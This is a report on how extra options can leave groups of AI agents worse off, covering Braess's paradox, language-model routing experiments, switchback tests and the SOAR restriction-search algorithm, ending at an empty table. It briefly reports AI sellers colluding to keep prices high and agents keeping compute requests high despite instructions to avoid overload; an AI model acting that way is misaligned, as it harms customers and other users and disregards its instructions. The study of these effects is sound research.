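# Restricting what AI agents may do to prevent collective losses

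## How an extra option can leave every agent worse off

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling services or making purchases, for a user or a firm. Agents that work for different people often share services, markets and networks, so each agent's choices affect how well the others do. When all the agents use an extra option, they can all end up worse off than before it existed, even though each is right to use it. One remedy is to restrict what agents may do, by removing the option or limiting how often they may use it. The theory behind this comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from research on road traffic, where the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the effect in 1968.

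An extra option can leave every agent in a group worse off because an agent can decline the option for itself but cannot stop the others from taking it. An agent acting alone cannot lose by getting an extra option, provided it chooses well, since it can always ignore the option.

### Terms

An agent's action space is the set of actions open to it in a given setting. A shopping agent's might include searching, comparing prices, buying and cancelling. A restriction is a rule or technical limit that removes actions from the action space or caps how often agents may take them. In *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon define a restriction that removes actions as any subset R of the action space A, and agents may choose only from R. A restriction is uniform if it is the same for every agent.

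An agent's payoff is whatever it tries to get more of for its user, such as money or saved time. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can increase its payoff by changing its own action alone. Agents can therefore remain in an equilibrium even when they all know it is bad for everybody.

A Braess-like loss occurs when adding an option lowers every agent's equilibrium payoff. An option that helps half the agents does not count, however much the others lose. The comparison is between the equilibrium with the option and the one without it. The price of anarchy instead measures how far an equilibrium falls short of perfect coordination. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the agents' total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the smallest total loss that any combination of actions could give.

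### Two shared services and a connector

Suppose that 4,000 agents each have to extract figures from a stack of invoices and then check them against a firm's accounts. Each step has its own shared service, but an agent can also do either step with a local tool on its user's machine. A shared service slows down as more agents use it, taking n/100 seconds when n agents do. A local tool always takes 45 seconds. At first, the checking service cannot read the extraction service's output format, so each agent must do one step on a shared service and the other locally.

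The agents split evenly, with 2,000 on each service. Each service then takes 20 seconds, so every agent finishes in 20 + 45 = 65 seconds. This is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched services would be one of 2,001 users and finish in 65.01 seconds (author's arithmetic).

Now somebody builds a free, instant connector that translates between the two formats, so that an agent can use both shared services. The first agent to try it needs about 20 + 20 = 40 seconds instead of 65. Others follow, and both services fill up. When all 4,000 agents use both, each service takes 40 seconds and each agent needs 80, which is 15 seconds more than before the connector existed.

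An agent gains nothing by going back to the local tool alone. If it does so for one step, it spends 45 seconds on that step and 40 on the other, which still runs on a shared service with 4,000 users. The total is 85 seconds, five more than using shared services for both steps. With only 4,000 agents, a shared service never takes longer than 40 seconds, while the local tool always takes 45. So the shared service is faster for each step whatever the other agents do, and a more capable agent would choose it too.

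The times in this example come from *On the Braess Paradox with Nonlinear Dynamics and Control Theory* (Colombo and Holden, 2016), which uses them for cars on a small road network. The invoices, services and connector are this report's adaptation. The rise from 65 to 80 seconds is harmless at first. The table (author's arithmetic) gives the times when some agents use the connector and the rest stay evenly split between the two old ways of working.

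| Agents using the connector | Seconds with the connector | Seconds without it | Average over all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first to switch) | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for one that goes back) | 80 |

In every row, an agent with the connector is faster than an agent without it, so the switching never stops on its own. The average time improves slightly until 500 agents have switched. Beyond 1,000 it is worse than it was at the start, and beyond 2,500 even the agents that use the connector are slower than they were before anyone had it. This happens because an agent's own time does not include the delay it causes others. The last agent to switch saves 5 seconds for its own user but adds a hundredth of a second to the job of each of the other 3,999 agents, or about 40 seconds in total (author's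 arithmetic).

Colombo and Holden also work out the best split for the group, shown in the second row, which puts 500 agents on the new route and 1,750 on each of the old ones. As they point out, this split is not an equilibrium. Each of the 3,500 agents without the connector would gain by using it. To maintain the split, somebody would have to let 500 agents use the connector and bar the rest, for an average gain of about a third of a second over having no connector (author's arithmetic).

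Removing the connector is much simpler and works almost as well. The agents again split evenly between their two original routes, and each needs 65 seconds. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) likens Braess's situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. In both cases the players would do better if they could persuade one another not to act selfishly, or if somebody forced them not to. A restriction does the latter without changing the agents' aims, since each still looks for its own fastest route, but among fewer routes. Gemp and colleagues instead let agents learn to give weight to one another's losses, and report better results for each agent and for the group on several test problems, including a Braess traffic network. Their approach requires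 access to how the agents learn, which somebody who only runs a shared service will usually not have.

### Braess's road network

The original example, a road network with these properties but different numbers, comes from *Über ein Paradoxon aus der Verkehrsplanung* (Braess, 1968), which Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Two routes lead from the start to the destination. Each consists of one road that clogs quickly, where the travel time is 10 times the flow of traffic, and one long road, where it is 50 plus the flow. With a total flow of 6, half the traffic takes each route and every driver needs 30 + 53 = 83 units of time.

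Braess then considered a link between the two routes, with a travel time of 10 plus the flow on it. While the link is empty, the trip across it takes only 70, so drivers switch to it. They stop switching when each of the three possible routes carries a flow of 2. All three routes then take 92, compared with 83 without the link. Unlike in the example of the 4,000 agents, the old routes stay in use here, so a Braess-like loss can occur even when only some agents take the new option.

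On his web page, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the effect counterintuitive but "not a real paradox", and attributes it to the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum. He adds that the same effect may occur in computer networks. *Preface to "On a Paradox of Traffic Planning"* (Nagurney and Boyce, 2005) explains that the flow Braess called "critical" in 1968 is what traffic researchers now call a user equilibrium.

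The loss also depends on how much traffic there is. According to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020), it occurs in Braess's network only when the total flow is between about 2.58 and 8.89. Below that range, all drivers take the new route and it does them no harm. Above it, nobody takes the new route.

The mathematical result does not depend on real-world examples, but it is hard to say how often the paradox occurs on real roads. Nagurney and Nagurney collect cases in which traffic improved after a closure: a new street in Stuttgart, 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day 1990, and a tunnel in Seoul in 1999. Many of these accounts come from the popular press, and travel times on real roads are hard to measure well. Demand is also hard to keep constant, and some drivers may have stayed at home. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), however, describes the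 paradox as "neither rare nor anomalous" under realistic assumptions.

### Language models in the same game

The argument assumes that agents find the option that is best for them individually. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested whether AI agents do this. They had 18 agents, each running on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, choose routes through a network for 40 rounds. One game had two routes. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and every agent has a cost of 300. The other game added a third route that bridged the two. No agent can do better than to take the bridge, whatever the others do, but when all 18 take it, every agent has a cost of 360.

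With two routes, the agents divided about equally on average, although the split varied from round to round. With three, their behaviour depended heavily on how the experimenters described the earlier rounds to them. When the agents saw a full transcript with everyone's choices and their own raw payoffs, an average of 4.7 of the 18 took the bridge. When they saw a short summary of their own choices and their regret, meaning how much better the best route would have been, the average was 17.7. Human players averaged 14.8 in an earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, on which Goodyear and colleagues modelled theirs.

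These agents were all copies of one model, so the exact shares may not carry over to newer models or to a mixed population. The more interesting result is that the format that best helped agents see which route was individually fastest also brought them closest to the collective loss. If that holds more widely, we should not expect Braess-like losses to go away as agents get better at serving their own users, and the losses may well get worse.

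### Kinds of restriction

In the early 1990s, computer scientists proposed "social laws", which restrict agents' actions in advance so that agents can pursue their own goals without obstructing one another. Removing actions to reach a better equilibrium is a branch of mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good result. In 2023, Oesterle and Sharon still called the literature on this branch "sparse".

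Restrictions on agents come in four kinds. Protocol rules fix the form and order in which agents deal with one another. For example, a rule might require a scheduling agent to answer a proposed meeting time before it sends a counter-proposal. Rate limits cap how many actions an agent may take in a period, as when a ticket seller lets each agent check for available seats once a minute. Prohibitions ban an action entirely. A restaurant platform might forbid agents to hold tables at several restaurants for the same evening. Shared interfaces restrict agents by leaving out functions. If every travel agent has to reach the airlines through one booking interface, and that interface has no function for reserving a seat without paying, no agent can do it.

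The boundaries between these kinds of restriction are loose. For example, one could remove the connector by prohibiting its use or by giving all agents an interface to the two services that leaves it out. The effect on the 4,000 agents would be the same as long as they had no other way to access the connector.

The rule-setter is whoever imposes the restriction. It may be the agents' developer, a platform, a standards body, a government, the agents themselves, or a deployer, meaning the person or firm that puts an agent to work and gains from its success. A rule-setter has to answer three questions, all of which are harder than they look in the example.

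Whether removing the connector helps depends on the number of agents. With 4,000 agents, removing it cuts each agent's time from 80 seconds to 65. With 1,000 agents, it would raise the time from 20 seconds to 50 (author's arithmetic), and the rule-setter would have caused a loss.

Losing the connector could also hurt individual users. The 4,000 agents are identical, so the same options suit all of them, but real users differ. Someone whose local tool takes ten minutes would be much worse off without the connector.

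The restriction may not hold, because once the connector is removed and everyone's job takes 65 seconds again, a deployer who secretly builds a private connector can finish in 40.

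## Testing whether a restriction would cure the loss

Taking an option away from a group of agents helps them only if they settle into a better state without it. To test this, a rule-setter has to compare the states they settle into with and without the option under the same load, meaning the same number of agents with the same jobs. If every agent does worse with the option, removing it cures the loss, which is why the rule-setter should remove the connector when there are 4,000 agents.

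Early measurements can mislead because the average job is slightly faster than before while only a few hundred agents have found the connector. A rule-setter who stopped measuring then would keep the connector.

The comparison also needs a separate figure for each kind of user, because an overall average can hide a large gap between them. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 15 AI agents and five people chose between two roads that slow down as they fill. The average trip took 71 minutes, but the people averaged 44 and the agents 80. If adding an option caused such a gap, removing it would help one group at the other's expense, which is a different decision from ending a loss that everyone shares.

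### How the answer depends on load

Without the connector, n agents split evenly between the two shared services, so each service takes n/200 seconds and each agent needs n/200 + 45 seconds. With the connector, all the agents use both services as long as each service is faster than the local tool. Each service then takes n/100 seconds and each agent needs n/50 seconds. At 3,000 agents, both totals are 60 seconds.

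Beyond 4,500 agents, a service that everyone used would be slower than the local tool. Some agents therefore go back to the local tool for one step, until each service has 4,500 users and takes 45 seconds. At 6,000 agents, for example, 3,000 use the connector, the rest split evenly between the two old ways of working, and everyone needs 90 seconds. From 9,000 agents upward, the connector makes no difference because each service is as slow as the local tool even without the connector. The table gives the results (author's arithmetic).

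| Agents | Seconds with the connector | Seconds without it | Effect of removing it on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 30 seconds slower |
| 2,000 | 40 | 55 | 15 seconds slower |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 | none |
| 4,000 | 80 | 65 | 15 seconds faster |
| 4,500 | 90 | 67.5 | 22.5 seconds faster |
| 6,000 | 90 | 75 | 15 seconds faster |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 | none |

A ban that helps when there are 4,000 agents is therefore harmful when there are 2,000. Suppose 4,000 agents each do a job by day and 2,000 each do one at night. A permanent ban saves 60,000 seconds by day but adds 30,000 at night, while a daytime-only ban keeps the whole saving. An upgrade can also make a good ban harmful. If both services became twice as fast, 4,000 agents would each need 40 seconds with the connector and 55 without it (author's arithmetic), so keeping the old ban would delay each agent by 15 seconds.

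Research on traffic suggests that this dependence on load is general. Braess's road network also has a harmful range, and *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) proves the same for similar asymmetrical networks. According to *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand* (2023), if extra routes lengthen everyone's trip at one level of demand, they must have shortened trips at some lower level. The proof uses a running total to which each additional driver adds their own travel time. Extra routes can never increase this total, so longer trips at one load must be offset by shorter trips at a lower one. The same paper notes that a harmful route may become useful again when demand rises further. A rule-setter therefore cannot assume that a system with more parts than the example has only one harmful range.

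### Running the test in simulation

In a simulation, the rule-setter can hold the load fixed, remove one option at a time and let the agents settle again. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, did this with maps of main roads. For Boston, they calculated the equilibrium for 10,000 vehicles an hour travelling from Harvard Square to Boston Common, then closed each of the 246 road links in turn. Most closures lengthened the average trip, but six shortened it, as did seven of 217 closures in London and 12 of 319 in New York. So only about 2 to 4 per cent of the links were worth closing (author's arithmetic), even though the Boston test used the traffic level at which selfish driving wasted the most time. If services that agents share behave like road networks, most bans picked without a test will do harm.

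Youn and colleagues point out that the links worth closing may also depend on where the trip starts and ends. In the invoice example, a different start and end would correspond to agents with a different mix of jobs.

A simulation can give the wrong answer if its figures for how quickly a service slows down are wrong. If each shared service took a third less time than the rule-setter had measured, the connector would help groups of up to 4,500 agents instead of 3,000. The 4,000 agents would then need about 53 seconds with it and 58 without it (author's arithmetic), so the measuring error would have led to a harmful ban. Physical details also affect the results for roads. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) simulated the movement of vehicles through a small network and found that an added shortcut helped at low demand and hurt at high demand. The average increase in travel time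 ranged from 10 to 16 per cent depending on the length of the roads, and on longer roads the shortcut only began to do harm at higher levels of traffic.

The other weak point is how the simulated agents behave. Youn and colleagues assumed that every driver finds the quickest route. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) drops that assumption and sets up the comparison with and without an added route for a population where some players follow others. For AI agents, it is safest to run the simulation with the actual agents, because the test can give a different result when they do not play the equilibrium.

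### A with-and-without test on language models

Goodyear and colleagues had their 18 GPT-4o agents play the routing game both with and without the bridge, so their results can serve as a test of this kind. They ran the two versions as separate experiments, so the agents brought no habits from one into the other. They also ran each version with eight ways of describing the earlier rounds. Each agent saw either a full transcript or a summary, either its own choices or everyone's, and either its payoffs or its regret.

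With summaries, an average of 10.9 to 17.7 of the 18 agents took the bridge, depending on the other details. With full transcripts, the average ranged from 4.7 to 17.5. Two standard learning algorithms averaged about 13.8 in the same game.

The table shows how this changed the average cost per agent, which in equilibrium is 300 without the bridge and 360 with it. This report's author calculated the figures from the route counts that Goodyear and colleagues report, assuming the spreads they give are standard deviations.

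| How agents saw the earlier rounds | Average cost without the bridge | Average cost with the bridge | Change due to the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (four formats) | 306 to 314 | 319 to 358 | 5 to 52 higher |
| Full transcript (four formats) | 350 to 371 | 325 to 353 | 10 to 33 lower |

The paradox appeared in all four summary formats and in none of the transcript formats because the agents behaved differently without the bridge. Agents with summaries split fairly evenly, with about 40 per cent on the less crowded route. Agents with transcripts crowded onto one route, leaving only about 15 per cent on the other. This crowding was so bad that they did better with the bridge, and a rule-setter who removed it would have made them worse off.

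Identical agents may find the good equilibrium harder to play than the bad one, because it requires half of them to act differently from the other half instead of all doing the same thing. Removing the connector could fail for the same reason. The 65-second figure assumes that the 4,000 agents split evenly between the two shared services. If they all chose the same one, each would need 40 + 45 = 85 seconds (author's arithmetic), five more than with the connector.

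Models newer than GPT-4o have the same problem. In their road experiment, Ezaki and colleagues also ran populations of 50 agents, with no people, on GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 OpenAI model. Each agent knew only its own recent roads and travel times. About 99 per cent of the agents changed roads every round, so the group moved back and forth together. The average trip took 96 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split.

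### Running the test on a live population

For a Braess-like loss, giving the connector to half the agents on a running service and comparing them with the other half gives the wrong answer, because the agents with the connector slow down the others. With 2,000 agents using the connector and 2,000 split evenly between the old ways of working, each shared service has 3,000 users and takes 30 seconds. The agents with the connector need 60 seconds and those without it need 75, so the connector appears to save 15 seconds (author's arithmetic). Giving it to all 4,000 would make each of them 15 seconds slower than if none had it.

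To avoid this, the rule-setter can switch the option on and off for everyone at once and compare the periods. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. In 1941, Cochran and colleagues used the method to measure the effect of diet on milk yield by alternating the diets of the same cows. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) explains that online marketplaces use it because only one version of the market exists at any time, so users of one version cannot affect users of the other.

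The main difficulty is carryover, in which events in one period affect results in the next. In Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, a broadcast message had led the agents to crowd onto one road, and after 30 rounds the researchers replaced it with a plain report of travel times. In the next round, 86 to 98 per cent of the agents switched roads, which moved the jam to the other road. Trips in that round took 94 to 100 minutes, compared with 92 before the change, but by rounds 36 to 50 they took 67 to 74. Anyone who had looked only at the first round after the change would have concluded that the new message did not help.

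A simple remedy is to discard the measurements from a short time after each switch, called a burn-in period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) calculates how much this helps in a model where carryover fades steadily. Without a burn-in, the error shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods, so cutting it to a tenth takes at least 1,000 times as many periods. With a burn-in, somewhat more than 100 times as many are enough (author's arithmetic). *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) shows how to estimate from the data how long carryover lasts.

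Long periods give carryover time to fade, but they also mean fewer switches, so the on and off periods may differ in other ways. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this trade-off as a central question in designing such experiments. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that daily or weekly rhythms and other changes made at the same time can also distort the result. Suppose the connector is on at night, when 2,000 agents are working, and off by day, when there are 4,000. The average job takes 40 seconds with the connector and 65 without it, so the connector appears to save 25 seconds per job, although by day it would add 15 (author's arithmetic). Choosing the on and off periods at random guards against this, as does recording the load and comparing only periods in which it was similar.

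Deployers can also react to the test. If they send more jobs when the service is quick, the load will differ between the options being tested. If they know that the connector will be back tomorrow, they may hold jobs until then. Choosing the periods at random does not solve either problem, but recording the load will reveal both.

### Losses that look similar

A shared service can disappoint everyone who uses it for reasons that have nothing to do with an extra option.

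The simplest is a plain shortage of capacity. Its sign is that even a planner who could tell every agent what to do could not avoid the loss, and the remedy is more capacity or less demand. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, show how to separate shortage from waste. In their experiment, agents had to get jobs done on two simulated servers before a deadline. When one round remained, there were nine unfinished jobs. Server A could complete six jobs in a round and server B two, so one job was bound to fail. If all nine agents chose A, however, only six jobs would be done, and the other two failures would be avoidable. In general, with n jobs, h rounds left and capacities a and b, sending everything to A wastes

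min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}

jobs. The first term is what both servers could finish and the second what A could finish alone. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of jobs to six or allowed a second round, the formula gave zero, and the waste did disappear in the two models they tested this way.

Identical agents can cause a similar loss by making the same choice. This case is recognizable because a single agent could gain by choosing differently, which means the agents are not in equilibrium. If eight agents choose server A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there but would be certain to finish it on B. The crowded road in the other experiment was an even clearer case. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on that road needed about 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone. An agent that uses the connector cannot gain by switching, because its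 old route would take five seconds longer.

When agents all move together, the remedy is to make them differ. Ezaki and colleagues tested the final round on five 2026 models. Every agent saw a record showing that server A had recovered from a failure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs out of a possible eight. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned away from A and completed 4.9. In a further test with four of the models, the researchers gave each agent a different number without telling it what to do with the number. Sol's average rose from 6 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from about 5 to 7.25. When all the agents in a group got the same number, Sol did worse than with no number. Haiku chose A every time whatever its number, so whether this remedy works depends on the model.

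Agents can also fail to coordinate, missing a better equilibrium that their existing options allow. A sign of this is that no agent would gain by leaving the better equilibrium once all of them expect it. With seven agents on server A and two on B, all eight possible jobs get done. An agent on A has no reason to move, because its chance of success is six in seven there and would be only two in three on B (author's arithmetic). If the nine agents each choose at random, they average at most 7.40 jobs, even with the best possible odds, because too many sometimes pick the same server.

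Coordination failures call for an announcement or an assignment. When the researchers gave each agent a private random number and a rule for using it to choose a server, Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. Luna did not benefit, and a looser rule that assigned only some of its agents lowered its average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25. In the example of the 4,000 agents, an announcement asking everyone to leave the connector alone would not work, because every agent would finish sooner by ignoring it.

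Removing an option can also end a coordination failure. If agents lose time converting between two file formats, banning one will help. A ban would then pass the with-and-without test even though announcing a standard format might have been enough, so it is worth trying the announcement first.

With collusion, the agents gain and somebody else loses. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, AI sellers kept prices high without any explicit way of agreeing to do so. Colluding agents earn higher payoffs than they would under competition, and the remedy is to audit them or change the market so that they compete. The with-and-without test can go wrong here if it counts only the sellers. Each seller may be right to offer discounts, but discounting leaves all of them with lower profits, so a ban on discounts would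 pass the test even though customers would pay higher prices. The comparison has to include everyone the option affects.

### Agents that ask for too much

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to a Braess-like loss. Five AI agents, each with a different task such as producing images or code, shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing power (20 trillion calculations a second). In each round, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 teraflops. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server divided 20 by the total, squared the result, and multiplied each request by that number. For example, when all five agents asked for 8, the total was 40 and each got 2 teraflops, a quarter of its request.

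Under these rules, an agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others do. If the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 by asking for 8 instead of 4 by asking for 4. If they ask for 8, it gets 2 instead of about 1.2. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to ask for 8 and get 2. If the server refused requests above 4, everyone would ask for 4 and get 4, so each agent gets half as much computing power without the limit as it would with it (author's arithmetic). There is no general shortage, since the server can give every agent twice what it gets in equilibrium.

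Huang and colleagues varied the agents' instructions but did not test such a cap. They told the agents to put their own results first, to put avoiding overload first, or to pursue both aims without a stated priority. They ran each version three times, for five rounds each time. The second and third versions reduced the overload compared with the first, but none prevented it. Some agents kept their requests high and left it to the others to cut back. Huang and colleagues conclude that hard constraints may be necessary. The game is small and its penalty for overload is unusually steep, but the result suggests that asking agents to be considerate is a weak substitute for limiting what they can request.

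### More sophisticated agents

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varied the agents but not their options, so the experiment is not strictly a Braess test. It still bears on whether better agents make overload more likely. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. They ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, which Johnson chose to represent software that runs on a device without a reliable internet connection. Johnson did 20 runs of 500 rounds for each capacity, starting each run from different random numbers.

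An agent that tried to use the resource scored a point if it was not overloaded and lost one if it was. For an agent that held back, the scores were reversed. In the simplest population, agents flipped a weighted coin. The most sophisticated populations combined different models that learned from their results and, in one version, formed groups.

The coin-flippers overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but the sophisticated populations did best when it could serve more than about half, and almost never overloaded it. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. At a capacity of one, the population that formed groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while its favoured agents won 84.2 per cent of the time.

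These wins are less enviable than they sound, because only the agents that stay away from the resource score in an overloaded round. The favoured agents must therefore have won at least 75 per cent of all rounds by staying away (author's arithmetic).

The coin-flippers also had an advantage, because their coin was weighted to match the ratio of capacity to agents, and the learning agents never see either number. Johnson calculated the coin-flippers' results rather than running them as language models. At a capacity of one, each agent tries one time in seven, so the resource is overloaded in about 26 per cent of rounds and unused in about 34 per cent (author's arithmetic). The comparison counts the overloaded rounds but not the unused ones. Johnson's advice that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars the same cheap software therefore goes further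 than the experiment supports. The finding that the ranking reverses at a certain ratio of capacity to agents is better supported, and it resembles the connector's change from helpful to harmful at 3,000 agents.

Johnson adds that in a companion experiment with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger and more capable models did worse in the same game. The two 2026 studies by Ezaki and colleagues used even newer models, but they varied what the agents knew or what the researchers told them and kept the agents' available choices the same.

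None of these experiments ran on a live service. Research preprints on AI agents appear to document no Braess-like loss among agents in actual use, although company records or news reports may contain cases. Such losses would be easy to miss. An operator that saw every job slow down after adding a feature would probably blame a shortage of capacity unless it had tried switching the feature off at the same load.

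## Choosing which actions to remove

Switching an option off and on tests one restriction at a time. A service with dozens of options has far too many possible restrictions to test on live agents, so the rule-setter has to narrow them down beforehand. If it knows what each agent would get from every combination of actions, it can do much of the narrowing by calculation. Oesterle and Sharon formulate the problem so that a computer can search through the possible restrictions.

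### Worst-equilibrium welfare

Under a restriction R, the agents play a smaller game that contains only the actions in R. This game may have several Nash equilibria, and the rule-setter cannot choose which of them the agents settle into. Oesterle and Sharon therefore judge R by its worst-equilibrium welfare, which is the agents' total payoff in the worst equilibrium that R leaves possible:

S(R) = min u(a), over all Nash equilibria a of the game restricted to R

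Here a lists one action for each agent, and u(a) is the sum of their payoffs. The task is to find the uniform restriction with the highest S(R). If the restriction did not have to be uniform, the problem would be trivial, because a rule-setter could permit each agent only one action and so dictate the outcome.

Without a restriction, the only equilibrium for the 4,000 agents with invoices to process is that they all use the connector, and their jobs take 320,000 seconds in total. Banning the connector cuts the total to 260,000 seconds. Banning the local tools would change nothing, because no agent uses them at this load (author's arithmetic).

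Oesterle and Sharon prove more generally that a ban can raise worst-equilibrium welfare only if it removes at least one action that an agent uses in the current worst equilibrium. Suppose a ban leaves all of those actions available. Each agent was already choosing its best action from the full set, and a smaller set cannot contain a better one. The current worst equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium, so worst-equilibrium welfare cannot rise.

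Agents are not necessarily in the worst equilibrium. *RAISE the Bar* (Oesterle, Grams and colleagues, 2024) gives the following two-player game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 6 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

They present it as a game in which no ban helps. Both players choose c and get 4 each, and banning c would leave them with 2 each. But both players choosing a, for 1 each, is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. Banning a would rule this out and raise the worst-equilibrium welfare from 2 to 8 (author's arithmetic), although it would change nothing for players who already choose c. No further uniform ban would help. The highest possible total is 9, when one player chooses b and the other c, but a rule that is the same for both cannot assign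 them different actions.

### The search algorithm

With three actions, a rule-setter can check every possible ban by hand. If the action is a quantity, such as how much to produce or how much computing power to request, there are infinitely many. Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm, SOAR (Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor), handles this case by making small cuts:

1. Find the worst equilibrium of the unrestricted game.
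2. For each action that a player uses in that equilibrium, create a candidate restriction by removing a small interval around the action.
3. Find the worst equilibrium of each candidate, and keep a note of the candidate with the highest welfare so far.
4. Cut each candidate further in the same way, until there is nothing left to remove. The answer is the best candidate found along the way.

The algorithm saves time by skipping any cut that would leave the current worst equilibrium in place. Oesterle and Sharon prove that the algorithm finds an optimal restriction if every restricted game has an equilibrium and the intervals are small enough.

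The number of candidates could in principle grow exponentially with the range of possible actions, but in the paper's experiments with the Cournot game, described below, it grew only with the square of the range. A range of 10 units needed 912 equilibrium calculations, and the paper's fitted curve implies about 98,000 for a range of 108 (author's arithmetic). That many calculations is practical when each takes a fraction of a second, as it does for two players with simple payoffs, but not when each requires a long simulation of language models.

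### Two producers and a cap

The Cournot game is a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In Oesterle and Sharon's example, two firms produce q₁ and q₂ units at a cost of 12 each, and the price is 120 minus total output. The first firm's profit is therefore

q₁ × (108 − q₁ − q₂)

and its most profitable output is 54 − q₂/2. The same formula holds for the other firm with the roles reversed. Both conditions are met only when each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. As with the connector, each firm ignores a cost that it imposes on the other, because every extra unit lowers the price for both.

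Suppose a rule caps each firm's output at 27 units. Each firm would like to produce at least 40.5 units whatever the other does within the cap, so both produce 27. Each then earns 27 × 54 = 1,458, 12.5 per cent more than before. No other pair of outputs would give them a higher combined profit (author's arithmetic), although their customers pay 66 per unit instead of 48. Oesterle and Sharon ran SOAR on versions of this game with ranges from 10 to 200 units, and the restrictions it found consistently raised the worst-equilibrium welfare by about 12.5 per cent.

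A ban can also remove the equilibrium action and still do harm. Suppose the rule-setter sees both firms producing 36, considers this too much, and forbids outputs strictly between 30 and 45. If both firms produced 30, either could raise its profit from 1,440 to 1,485 by producing 45 instead. The other firm would then prefer to produce 31.5, but its best permitted output is 30. The firms therefore end up at 45 and 30, with profits of 1,485 and 990, for a joint profit of 2,475, compared with 2,592 without the ban (author's arithmetic). The ban fails because it still permits a high output that is profitable for one firm to choose.

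The restriction that Oesterle and Sharon describe as optimal has a smaller version of this problem. It forbids only outputs between 27 and 54, a quarter of the range, while the cap removes three-quarters. But if one firm produces 27, the other earns 1,458 whether it produces 27 or 54. If it picks 54, the first firm's best reply is still 27, so the firms are in equilibrium with a joint profit of only 2,187 (author's arithmetic), less than with no ban. Oesterle and Sharon list this equilibrium among the cases in their appendix, but then call the good equilibrium unique.

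The remedy is to leave a margin by forbidding everything between 27 and 55. This breaks the tie, because a firm facing an output of 27 then strictly prefers to produce 27 too. A plain cap at 27 also works (author's arithmetic). A rule-setter using a search program should check that its equilibrium finder reports every tied equilibrium, because if the finder stops at the first one, the program could recommend a harmful rule.

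### A road that players use in part

Oesterle and Sharon also tested SOAR on a version of Braess's road network in which two players each divide a flow of traffic between routes. Each player i chooses the share xᵢ of its flow, from 0 to 1, that goes along the middle route. Its payoff is

17 − 4xᵢ² + (b − 5)xᵢ − 4xⱼ

where xⱼ is the other player's share and b is the fixed travel time on the roads that the middle route avoids. The last term is the harm that the other player's use of the middle route does.

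Each player does best by sending a share (b − 5)/8 of its flow along the middle route, but their combined payoff is highest when each sends (b − 9)/8, or nothing if that is negative. At b = 9, each player sends half its flow along the middle route, and their payoffs total 32. Closing the route would raise the total to 34. At b = 13, both players send everything along it, for a total of 34, and the best rule is to let each send up to half, which raises the total to 36 (author's arithmetic). So the best restriction may be a limit on how much agents use an option rather than a ban.

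SOAR came close to the predicted optimum for values of b from 4 to 18. Below 5 and above 17, restrictions could not improve the outcome because the players already chose what was best for both. The appendix's restriction for values between 5 and 9 has the same weakness as the one in the Cournot game. At b = 7, it forbids shares strictly between zero and a half, which leaves each player indifferent between choosing zero and choosing a half. If both choose a half, their total is 30, compared with 32.5 without a rule (author's arithmetic). Complete closure of the middle route avoids this problem.

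Both test games are small, with two players who each choose a single number, and the program has the exact payoffs. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that a shopping agent that decides what to buy, where and at what price would need a different method of removing actions. By considering only pure strategies, in which each player settles on one action instead of choosing at random, they also left out a risk that matters a great deal for AI agents.

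### Herding after a ban

Oesterle and Sharon turn Braess's paradox into a two-player game with three actions, called a, b and c:

| What the two players choose | What they get |
|---|---|
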